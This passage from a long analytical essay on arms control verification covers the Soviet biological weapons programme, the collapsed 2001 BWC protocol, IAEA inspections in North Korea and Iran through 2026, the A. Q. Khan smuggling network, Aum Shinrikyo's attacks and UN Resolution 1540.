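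The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. By the late 1980s tens of thousands of people were working in the programme at dozens of sites. They prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war.

American intelligence had suspicions throughout. Satellites photographed a test site on an island in the Aral Sea and guarded compounds with unusual ventilation and storage bunkers. But satellite images show only the roof above a fermenter, so analysts could not tell from them whether it made vaccines or weapons. They could count missile silos to within a few percent, but they badly underestimated how large and how advanced the biological programme was.

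The best physical evidence came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. After the United States publicly raised suspicions in 1980, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Some eminent American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found this plausible, and no outsider had a right to go and check. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible. A team led by Meselson mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. Investigators with access might have settled the question in weeks instead of 13 years.

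Insiders revealed far more about the programme than satellites had. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a programme about ten times as large as Western governments had thought. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992, took the name Ken Alibek, and provided much of the remaining detail.

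Britain and the United States used Pasechnik's information to press Moscow in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts kept them out of some rooms and denied any weapons work, but the visitors saw equipment that made little sense for vaccine work, and at one institute a scientist let slip that his colleagues were working with smallpox. Soviet officials toured American sites that December. Alibek, who was among them, had always believed that the United States had a weapons programme, but later wrote that the tour convinced him it did not. The Soviet Union may therefore have been competing partly with an American programme that no longer existed, and the United States had no accepted way to prove that it had stopped.

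In September 1992 Britain, the United States and Russia agreed to open their sites to each other. British and American experts visited more civilian sites in Russia in 1993 and 1994, and Russian experts visited sites in the West, including drug company plants. The visits gradually stopped after a dispute over military laboratories, and Russia never opened its main ones. Kazakhstan went much further. It let Americans into the huge Soviet anthrax plant it had inherited at Stepnogorsk and accepted their help to dismantle it.

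Three governments working together without a global body therefore confirmed much of what the defectors had told them, but they could not confirm that the programme had ended. The US government still says that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme, which Russia denies.

### Why the 2001 protocol collapsed

The Soviet revelations persuaded many governments that the biological convention needed inspectors too. They began negotiating a protocol in 1995, and by the spring of 2001 the chairman had a complete draft of about 200 pages. Under it, members would declare their most relevant facilities, such as high-security laboratories and vaccine plants. A new organisation would visit declared sites at random to encourage honest reporting, help clear up doubts about declarations, and investigate when one member accused another of a violation.

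In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said that redrafting could not fix it. The other members could have gone ahead alone, but they thought a protocol would be worth little without the country with the largest biotechnology industry. The talks ended that year.

The American objections deserve serious consideration because a state could make a dangerous quantity of a biological agent in a small building, using equipment that breweries and drug companies also use, and would leave that building off its declaration. Around 1999, a Pentagon agency had a small plant built from ordinary commercial equipment to find out whether anyone would notice, and nobody did.

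False alarms were another worry. Suppose the world has 10,000 sites that could make biological weapons, five of them are doing so, and a visit raises the alarm at half of the guilty sites and, by mistake, at 2 percent of the innocent ones. Visiting every site would produce about 200 false alarms and two or three true ones, so only about one alarm in 80 would be real. That is much worse than the one in eleven in the earlier example of a hundred reactors, because there are so many more innocent sites. Inspections that missed violations would also make cheaters appear to be complying.

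American companies also feared for their secrets. A drug company's most valuable asset may be a particular strain of microbe or a way of growing it, and an inspector could leave with the strain in a sample tube. The Pentagon had similar fears about its defensive research, since visits might show an enemy which germs American soldiers had no protection against. Here again transparency conflicts with security, but more severely than with nuclear weapons, because inspectors can count warheads that are covered but usually can't check what a microbe is for without learning what it is.

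Supporters of the protocol replied that nobody expected it to catch every cheat. They argued that visits would make a large programme like the Soviet one harder to disguise and give governments a formal way to pursue their suspicions. Hosts would have controlled what visitors saw. Critics complained that American negotiators had helped to weaken the visits to protect industry, and that Washington had then rejected the draft as too weak. The complaint had some merit, but stronger visits would have placed a greater burden on companies, and it is hard to see how any draft could have resolved both the Pentagon's doubts about detection and the industry's fears about exposure.

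### Artificial intelligence and the current talks

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the biological convention, using an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". He did not explain how the system would work. The offer was surprising because the United States had ended the earlier talks.

Presumably software would search scientific papers, trade records, satellite images and other data for patterns that human analysts miss. It could help a great deal if it reduced false alarms. In the example of 10,000 sites, cutting the false alarm rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent would leave about ten false alarms and two or three true ones, so about one alarm in five would be real. Somebody would still need the right to visit the flagged sites, and other governments would want to know who had built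 the system and chosen its data. American and Russian experts never settled that problem for a much simpler machine, the one meant to show a green light for a genuine warhead.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have been discussing verification again since December 2022, when they set up a working group to find ways to strengthen the convention. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. It missed its target of finishing by the end of 2025, and in late 2026 the convention still had no verification system.

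Scientific advice looks like a more achievable goal. The Global Challenges Foundation mentions continuing talks on a mechanism to review new science and technology. *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention* (Lopez Conte, 2026) describes meetings on the subject convened by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Such a mechanism might help members agree on what inspectors should look for, but it would not authorize inspections.

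The convention's task is also growing. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that new measures must also cover threats to agriculture and materiel, and threats that AI makes possible. She may well be right about the threats, but a longer list gives each government more to object to. NTI, an American group that works on nuclear and biological dangers, says in *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) that the convention faces "a defining test" as the science accelerates.

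### The institution or the weapon

The OPCW may explain the better record of the chemical ban, and the lack of inspectors may explain the Soviet biological weapons programme. Iraq is a test of both explanations. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN commission UNSCOM searched for biological weapons there. It could go almost anywhere in the country, and sanctions were to remain in place until Iraq complied.

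| Hidden programme | Inspectors' position | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | No access until 1991 | Satellite images, the Sverdlovsk leak and above all defectors |
| Iraqi biological weapons | Very broad powers, backed by sanctions | Inspectors traced suspicious imports, then a senior official defected |
| Syrian chemical weapons after 2014 | Broad powers on paper, with an obstructive host | Inspectors found gaps in the declaration, then a new government let them search |

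UNSCOM's inspectors discovered that Iraq had imported far more of the nutrients used to grow bacteria than its hospitals could need. When confronted, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had made biological agents. It did not admit putting them into weapons until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law fled to Jordan the following month. Inspectors can therefore uncover a biological programme, even if they need some luck. But Iraq had to accept these inspections because it had lost a war, and no great power would accept them voluntarily.

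Syria hid chemical munitions for over a decade despite having inspectors. The type of weapon and the presence of inspectors both seem to matter less than whether the government wants to cooperate or can be forced to.

The OPCW's greatest success, overseeing the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, would be hard to repeat with biological weapons. Small groups can make enough poison gas to kill civilians, as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did in the 1990s, but an army needs tonnes of it, and shells or bombs to deliver it. Destroying the stockpiles therefore removed a capability that would take years to rebuild. Germs multiply, so a state that destroyed all but a few vials of its stock could soon start again. Inspectors who watched the destruction would learn little about whether the state had given up its ability to make the weapons.

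The nature of the weapons probably explains more of the difference between the two bans than the institutions do. A biological copy of the OPCW, with routine visits to thousands of laboratories, would cost a lot and might miss the most dangerous ones. The lack of an institution did most damage at Sverdlovsk, where no outside inspectors had the right to examine the bodies, interview witnesses or enter the suspect building. The UN Secretary-General can already send experts to investigate alleged use of chemical or biological weapons, as he did in Syria in 2013. But he relies on a list of volunteers from national laboratories, they need the host's consent to enter, and a leak from a secret laboratory might not count as use. A small permanent team with a clear right to investigate suspicious outbreaks would fill that gap for far less money than a full inspectorate, although the Soviet Union would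 surely have kept it out in 1979.

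## North Korea and Iran: what happens after a violation is found

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) caught both North Korea and Iran breaking their promises about nuclear material. Its inspectors reported this in good time in both cases, and most of the problems came afterwards. North Korea went on to build dozens of nuclear weapons. Iran has none as far as anyone knows, but in November 2026 no outsider could say where its nearly weapons-grade uranium was.

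### How inspectors keep count

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliges most states to accept safeguards, is a bargain. The five members that may keep nuclear weapons for now (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members give up nuclear weapons but keep the right to civilian nuclear power. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

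Much of the checking concerns enrichment. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain an explosion. Centrifuges raise that share to between 3 and 5 percent for most power stations and to about 90 percent for a bomb.

A member first declares its nuclear material and shows the agency the designs of its plants. Inspectors then check the amounts of material, much as an auditor checks cash. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of enriched uranium, receives 50 and ships out 60. It should have 90 left. If inspectors measure only 88, they have to decide whether measurement errors could explain the missing 2 kilograms.

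Inspectors can't watch every site constantly, so they put seals on containers and cameras in storerooms. If a seal is intact, they don't have to measure the contents again. The agency calls this *continuity of knowledge*, and it is hard to recover once lost. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send the dust to laboratories, which can measure the enrichment of single particles. In January 2023, dust from Fordow, an underground plant where Iran had declared enrichment up to 60 percent, contained particles at almost 84 percent, which Iran blamed on unintended fluctuations.

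The agency measures nuclear material against a *significant quantity*, roughly the amount a state would need for a first bomb, allowing for waste, though skilled designers can build one with less. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium enriched to 20 percent or more). The agency aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

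### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Until 1991 inspectors mostly checked what states had declared. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha without finding any material missing. After the Gulf War, inspectors used broad new powers to uncover a secret nuclear weapons programme with thousands of staff. Iraqi scientists had tried several ways of enriching uranium, including a method based on giant electromagnets, which the United States had used in the 1940s and then dropped as inefficient. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors did not visit.

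The agency's accounts of the declared uranium had been correct, but other governments could learn almost nothing from them about whether Iraq was building a bomb. The consultants behind the 1946 plan had feared something close to this when they rejected inspection.

In response, IAEA members drew up the *Additional Protocol* in 1997. States that accept it must also declare uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, and certain research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can also ask to visit undeclared places, usually with a day's notice, and take dust samples there. But the protocol is voluntary, and Iran applied it only from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency cannot credibly rule out hidden nuclear material in Iran unless Iran applies the protocol again.

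Inspectors with wider access rights still need to know which building to enter, and the governments with the best satellites and spies are more likely to know that than the agency is.

### North Korea's false declaration

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from used reactor fuel on a single occasion in 1990. That is about a hundredth of a significant quantity.

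Inspectors took samples at the laboratory in Yongbyon where North Korea had separated plutonium. One form of plutonium slowly decays into another element, americium, with about 5 percent decaying in the first year and about 13 percent within three years. Chemical separation removes the americium that has built up, so the amount in a sample shows when someone last separated the plutonium. Laboratories, some of them American, found that North Korea had separated plutonium at least three times between 1989 and 1991.

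The samples proved that the declaration was false, but they could not show how much plutonium was missing. The waste might have shown this. American spy satellites had photographed two places near the laboratory that looked like waste stores, one of which North Korea had covered with earth and planted with trees. The United States gave the pictures to the IAEA, whose head, Hans Blix, showed them to its board in February 1993. The agency then demanded a *special inspection* of both places.

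The agency needed both the photographs and the samples. The photographs alone would have been an accusation by North Korea's main enemy, and inspectors could not have learned where to look from the samples. North Korea complained, correctly, that the agency was working from American intelligence. A global body without its own satellites has to accept such help and then check it, and in this case the plutonium evidence gave the board an independent reason to believe the Americans.

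North Korea refused the inspection, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. The board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which in May asked it to reconsider leaving. China abstained from the vote and opposed sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, just before the three-month notice period ended. The following year it unloaded its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence about its past plutonium production. American officials considered bombing Yongbyon, but a war could have killed hundreds of thousands of people in South Korea.

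In October 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to stop producing plutonium and to remain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. For eight years IAEA inspectors confirmed that the plants at Yongbyon were idle. The agreement was between two rivals, but a global body checked compliance, and for plutonium it worked. It collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and exploded its first nuclear bomb in October 2006.

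The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council again in February 2003, but the Council took no action and imposed broad sanctions only after the 2006 test. Other governments had had 14 years' warning from the 1992 samples. They delayed the bomb with a deal, but none was willing to accept the consequences of stopping it altogether. In 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

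### The 2015 deal with Iran

Iran's case began when its secret nuclear plants came to light in 2002. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and this time the Council acted. It ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and, when Iran refused, imposed sanctions with the votes of Russia and China.

In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with China, Russia, the United States, Britain, France and Germany. In return for relief from sanctions, Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride gas, which contains about 200 kilograms of uranium. It would enrich only at Natanz, with 5,060 first-generation centrifuges. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol and let inspectors monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts. Most of these limits were to last for 10 or 15 years.

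The negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, a period called the breakout time. Engineers measure enrichment work in *separative work units*. Each of Iran's old centrifuges does roughly 0.9 units a year, so 5,060 of them do about 4,550. The breakout time in years is the work needed for one bomb divided by that figure.

| Starting material | Work for 25 kg of uranium-235 at 90 percent | Time with 5,060 old centrifuges |
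|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | About 5,400 units | 14 months |
| The permitted stock, then natural uranium | About 4,400 units | Just under 12 months |
| Uranium already at 60 percent | About 62 units | 5 days |

These rough figures leave out the time needed to rearrange the centrifuges and the months or longer needed to turn the uranium into a working weapon. But they explain why enrichment to 60 percent alarmed governments so much, even though it sounds well short of weapons grade. A plant that has enriched uranium from 0.7 to 60 percent has already removed nearly all the unwanted uranium and done about 99 percent of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

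Iran kept to the deal's main limits for more than three years. In May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal, and the United States reimposed its sanctions. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that Iran dropped its commitments one at a time from May 2019 and stopped observing them altogether in February 2021. In June 2022 it removed the cameras the agency had installed under the deal. Iran could then make centrifuges unobserved, and the agency will never be able to reconstruct how many it made.

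By 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent. No other member without nuclear weapons has made such material. Iran's stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* gives the usual estimate that the stock would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, stressed that this did not mean Iran had a weapon, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*.

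On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement over traces of uranium at undeclared sites, not over this stock, which Iran had declared. The agency had been asking about the traces since 2019 without getting a credible explanation.

### The strikes and the missing uranium

Israel began bombing Iran the next day. The United States joined on 22 June, and the attacks ended two days later. They destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's working enrichment plants, which had held more than 20,000 centrifuges. They also hit workshops that made centrifuges and the part of a plant at Isfahan where Iran could turn uranium into the metal needed for a bomb. American officials estimated that the attacks had set back Iran's programme by anywhere from a few months to two years.

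The inspectors stopped work when the bombing started and left the country by the end of June. Until then, they had verified all but 8 kilograms of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent, and had visited Fordow on 10 June and one of the plants at Natanz on 11 June. On 12 June Iran told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and agreed to an inspection the following day. The agency cancelled the visit because of the attack, and it still does not know exactly where the plant is.

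In July 2025 Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. It later let inspectors visit plants that had not been bombed, and in September it signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections everywhere. Iran never carried out the agreement and formally ended it in November, after the agency's board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium.

The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms of the 60 percent uranium is still at one site, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* judged that the stockpile had probably survived. Before the strikes, Iran had stored highly enriched uranium in tunnels at Isfahan. In early 2026, satellite photographs showed vehicles regularly coming and going at a tunnel entrance. The vehicles could have been moving uranium or clearing rubble, and the agency could not tell which without entering.

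American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 26 February 2026, with Grossi present as an adviser. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. A ceasefire followed in April and a memorandum in June, but the 60 days for negotiating a final agreement ran out in August without one, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). Under the memorandum, Iran would at least have diluted its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). Vice-President Vance said Iran had also agreed to invite inspectors back (AFP, *Iran agrees to invite IAEA inspectors back, says US*, 2026), but they did not get into the bombed plants.

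By November the agency could inspect only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran refused to send its enriched uranium abroad. *Iran 'vạch lằn ranh đỏ'*, on the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới, reports that Iran's foreign minister wanted firm guarantees against another attack because fighting had resumed 15 days after the June agreement.

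### Force in place of inspection

The strikes removed most of Iran's known capacity to enrich uranium, which inspectors could not do. Whether the strikes made a bomb less likely depends on how long Iran would need to build one and how long other governments would take to notice and respond.

Before June 2025 Iran would have needed less than a week to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, but inspectors visited so often that they would probably have noticed within days. If Iran still has its 60 percent uranium and has hidden a single group of 174 modern centrifuges, each doing 5 units of enrichment work a year, the group would do 870 units a year and could produce enough for a bomb in about 26 days. (Outside estimates of the centrifuges' output vary.) Such a group is less than a hundredth of what Iran had installed before the strikes, and would fit in a small building. Iran may have no such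 group, but the agency cannot rule it out because it has had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021. The strikes probably lengthened the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for a bomb from days to weeks or months, but they also left no known limit on how long inspectors might take to notice.

*Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial in The Jewish Press, argues that Iran brought the strikes on itself by amassing far more highly enriched uranium than any civilian programme could need and refusing to account for it. It is hard to dispute that the stockpile exceeded civilian needs. But the editorial gets the order of events wrong, because inspectors had verified almost the whole stockpile before the bombing, and Iran stopped accounting for it afterwards.

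A better defence is that knowing about the uranium had not helped much. Inspectors had watched the stockpile grow for four years, and nobody had managed to stop it. If Iran had decided to enrich it further, other governments would have had only days to respond. On this view, it was worth knowing less about the threat if Iran had fewer than its 20,000 centrifuges.

That argument has some force, but only if the attackers use the extra time to reach a settlement or are prepared to keep bombing. The United States and Israel attacked again eight months later, and the uranium was still missing.

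Earlier strikes had mixed results. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by expanding the secret effort that inspectors uncovered ten years later. In 2007, Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor that IAEA inspectors had not known about, and Syria is not known to have tried to build another. A strike seems to work best on a single large target before it contains any nuclear material, and much less well on uranium that workers can load onto trucks.

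Force has also made inspections harder to accept. Iran's mission in Vienna claimed in November 2026 that attackers could use inspectors' information to choose targets. The Jewish Press replies that transparency is the surest protection against attack, but the plants that Israel and the United States bombed were mostly ones that Iran had declared and inspectors had visited. This is an especially sharp case of the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. Iran's legal position is much weaker, because its safeguards agreement has no clause that lets it suspend inspections because of an attack. The head of its nuclear agency has even demanded that the IAEA condemn the strikes first, though Grossi has repeatedly said that nobody should ever attack a nuclear facility. Iran also says that safe access to the bombed sites is impossible. The four Western governments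 answer, in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), that no technical or safety reason now keeps inspectors out.

Other governments will notice that North Korea left the treaty, built a bomb and has not been attacked, while Iran stayed in and has been bombed in two campaigns. The comparison is not entirely fair, because North Korea's artillery had also long protected it, but it gives a nervous government little reason to stay in the treaty.

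### The review conference

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty normally meet every five years to review it. The 2026 conference opened in New York on 27 April and ended on 22 May without a substantive agreement. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) notes that this was the third failure in a row. Members last agreed on a final document in 2010.

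Iran was a large part of why the 2026 NPT Review Conference failed to agree on a final document. According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), the first draft mentioned Iran's non-compliance, but a later version said only that Iran must never develop nuclear weapons. Negotiators had also dropped their concerns about North Korea and a call for new talks between Washington and Moscow. Diplomats cited in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) said the United States insisted on keeping the sentence about Iran. Iran still rejected it, and objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its plants. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, never put the document to the members because he could see that they did not agree.

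The failure changes nobody's legal duties, and inspections continue in other countries. But the conference works by consensus, so any of the treaty's 191 members can block a statement about its own conduct.

### From the board to the Security Council

On 9 September 2026, the IAEA's 35-member board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The agency's statute had required this step since the finding of June 2025, but the board delayed it for 15 months to give Iran time to cooperate.

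Russia, China and Niger voted against the resolution. In *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Arms Control Association expected little to follow, because Russia and China can veto any new measure and had already condemned the resolution. In AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group calls the referral "an exercise in futility". Grossi went to the Council in October and asked Iran for access, but his request imposed no penalty.

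The agency can therefore establish a violation by a clear majority and on good evidence, but a single permanent member of the Security Council can still veto any response. Better inspectors would not fix this, because nobody on the Council needs more proof that Iran is keeping inspectors out. Permanent members do not always use the veto. In 2006 Russia and China disliked Iran's programme enough to support sanctions, but relations between the great powers have changed since then, more than Iran has.

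The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal anticipated this problem and made sure that a veto could not block the return of sanctions. Under the Council resolution that endorsed the deal, any remaining participant could complain of a serious breach. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany triggered this *snapback* in August 2025, and six old resolutions came back into effect on 28 September. They again require Iran to stop all enrichment.

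This is perhaps the cleverest answer so far to the problem that Baruch raised in 1946, and a future agreement on another technology could copy it. But it requires the great powers to settle the penalty in advance, while they still agree, and it leaves individual governments to enforce the sanctions. Iran considers the restored resolutions "null and void", and Russia and China do not recognise them either. China's refusal matters far more than most countries' would, because it is the main buyer of Iran's oil. In the earlier example of ten states that had promised sanctions, cheating became worthwhile once five of them kept trading. If one of the ten had bought most of the cheater's exports, its refusal alone might have made cheating worthwhile.

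## Smugglers and terrorists: when the danger is not a government

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had led Pakistan's enrichment programme, sold centrifuge designs and parts from the late 1980s until 2003. His known customers were Iran, North Korea and Libya. Arms control treaties bind governments, and inspectors mostly visit sites that governments declare, but Khan's suppliers were private companies, which had made no declarations.

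(Khan was not entirely a private operator himself. He ran a government laboratory, and many outsiders doubt Pakistan's claim that he acted without official help.)

### A network in pieces

Khan learned about centrifuges in the Netherlands in the 1970s, while working for a supplier to the European enrichment company Urenco. According to a Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005), he had 16 days of unsupervised access to advanced designs there. American intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch authorities not to arrest him, because they wanted to keep watching him.

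Khan's network later spread its work across several countries. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said the network could design a component in one country, make it in a second, ship it through a third and assemble it in a fourth, for a customer in a fifth. Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia* reports that investigators identified about half a dozen key workshops. The network chose each workshop for the kind of part it could make.

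The best known was a factory in Malaysia that also made parts for cars and the oil industry. Malaysian investigators said in a police statement, published by Iran Watch, that the parts it made for the network could not form a complete centrifuge on their own. This helped to excuse a local company, but it also meant that a Malaysian official visiting the factory might have noticed nothing wrong.

The CIA saw more because it followed the goods across borders. It had penetrated the factory by August 2003, according to the journalists Sanger and Bonner, and its satellites tracked five containers of parts to Dubai. There the containers were relabelled "used machinery" and moved to the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship bound for Libya. On 4 October the Italian coast guard stopped the ship at Taranto and seized the containers. The CIA and its British counterpart, MI6, had arranged the search, according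 to Time's *The Man Who Sold the Bomb*. They told Malaysia, which had legal power over the factory, about the deal in November, a month after the seizure, The Washington Times (2004) reported.

Libya renounced its nuclear programme in December. *AQ Khan Redux*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that the seizure let the United States and Britain show Libya how much they knew without exposing some of their sources. The seizure also led South African police to a workshop in Johannesburg. The equipment found there could have run an array of 1,000 centrifuges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*.

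A long supply chain gives governments several chances to break it. Suppose a shipment has to pass through five countries, and each has a 20 percent chance of spotting it. The shipment gets through only 33 percent of the time. But smugglers choose their route, and if three of the five countries on it check nothing, the shipment gets through 64 percent of the time. Jan Eliasson, then the UN's deputy head, warned in 2014 that terrorists and traffickers tend to target countries with poorly monitored ports and borders (Global Issues, *Gaps Remain in U.N. WMD Resolution*, 2014).

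Some steps in nuclear smuggling are hard to move to another country, however. Khan could have shipped his goods through many ports, but he needed precision workshops, which far fewer countries had. An agreement among the countries with such workshops could therefore do much to curb nuclear smuggling, even if much of the world stayed out.

The seizure of the *BBC China* came very late. According to *Time*, the CIA began tracking Khan only in the late 1990s, about a decade after Iran received its first drawings. The agencies learned more by waiting, but the network kept selling. Pakistan pardoned Khan in 2004 and never let foreign investigators question him.

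### Stopping cargoes without a treaty

To search a merchant ship on the high seas, a warship generally needs permission from the state where that ship is registered. In December 2002 Spanish forces boarded a vessel in the Arabian Sea and found North Korean missiles bound for Yemen under sacks of cement. The United States let the cargo go because it could find no legal ground for keeping it.

President Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative the following May. By September eleven governments had agreed on its principles. They would share intelligence, search suspicious ships in their own ports and waters, and seriously consider letting the others board ships that flew their flags. More than 100 governments have since endorsed these principles. The initiative has no treaty, headquarters or inspectors of its own.

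The United States also made separate agreements with Panama, Liberia and other countries where many of the world's merchant ships are registered. Under some of these, the United States may assume a country has consented if it does not answer a request to board one of its ships within a few hours. Boarding still requires the country's consent, as all inspections do, but the governments have agreed in advance on how it can be given.

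It is hard to know how well the initiative works, because governments keep most interceptions secret. American officials credited it with the *BBC China* seizure, but others familiar with the operation said the seizure was a separate effort. China has never joined, and members have no general right to stop a Chinese ship on the high seas.

A coalition does have the clear advantage of secrecy. In October 2003 Pakistan held an elected seat on the UN Security Council. If the CIA and MI6 had needed the Council's approval to search the *BBC China*, Khan's own government would have heard about the plan before the ship reached Italy.

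### A cult in a well-policed country

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, did almost all of its weapons work inside one rich country with capable police. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalyptic war and recruited science graduates. The cult turned to biological weapons after it failed to win influence through elections, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*. In 1990 its members sprayed what they thought was a deadly toxin near American bases and the Japanese parliament, but the spray was harmless and nobody noticed. In 1993 they released anthrax over a neighbourhood. Residents complained of the smell and some pets and birds died, but no people were hurt. Bleek concludes in *CNS Issue Brief* that repeated failure did not dissuade the cult.

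The cult had more success with the nerve agent sarin. In June 1994 members released it at night in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges who were hearing a case against the cult. Eight people died, one of them years later. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin on five trains in the Tokyo subway. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 1999) gives a toll of 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured, though other counts differ slightly.

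Japanese police had been collecting clues for years. In 1989 a lawyer preparing a case against the cult vanished with his wife and baby son, and police found a cult badge in their home. After the Matsumoto attack, investigators focused on an innocent local man whose wife the attack had left in a coma. In July 1994 villagers near the cult's main compound, in a different prefecture, complained of fumes, and by November police chemists had found a residue of sarin in the soil there. A national newspaper reported this on 1 January 1995, and the cult hurriedly destroyed most of its stock. Police planned a large raid for 22 March. The cult learned that a raid was coming and attacked the subway two days before it, apparently to disrupt the police.

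Prefectural police forces held different clues, much as governments each saw a part of Khan's network. The police were also wary of investigating a registered religion, and they had a weak legal basis for acting on the soil samples because Japan had no law specifically against making sarin until April 1995.

The cult had wanted to kill far more people. It had money, a purpose-built factory and several years, but the factory never produced sarin on the planned scale, and the cult made a small batch in a hurry for the subway attack. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, used the accounts of key insiders to explain the difficulties it had with one agent after another. Those difficulties limited the harm in the 1990s, but they would offer less protection if the technical steps became easier, since Aum had plenty of determination and the police found it too late.

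An international inspectorate would probably not have helped. The Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force, and even today its inspectors mostly visit declared plants. Only the Japanese authorities could have put the clues together and entered the compound in time. This supports the view that better national policing is the way to stop terrorists, though it also shows that a wealthy state can fail at it.

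### A duty on every state

After the September 11 attacks and the exposure of Khan's network, the UN Security Council tried to make every government do its own policing. In April 2004 it unanimously adopted *Resolution 1540* (2004) under Chapter VII of the Charter, which made the resolution binding on all UN members, including those that had never signed the weapons treaties. In *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, the British diplomat MacNaughtan (2026) calls it the only universal, legally binding instrument that obliges states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors.

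It imposes three duties. States must not help non-state actors get these weapons. They must pass and enforce laws that forbid anyone to make, own, move or use them, or to finance such work. And they must control the materials by accounting for them, guarding them, policing borders and licensing exports. The Council had in mind gaps like Japan's missing law on sarin and Malaysia's unsuspecting manufacturer.

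The Council did not define most of these requirements. Controls must be "appropriate" and "effective", and each government decides what those words mean. In a presentation on the resolution, Prenat (2015) noted that it specifies what states must do but not how. A committee of the Council's 15 members collects reports, with the help of up to nine experts, but does not investigate or prosecute violations. The Council also asked states to cooperate against smuggling, but gave them no new right to board ships after China objected to stronger wording.

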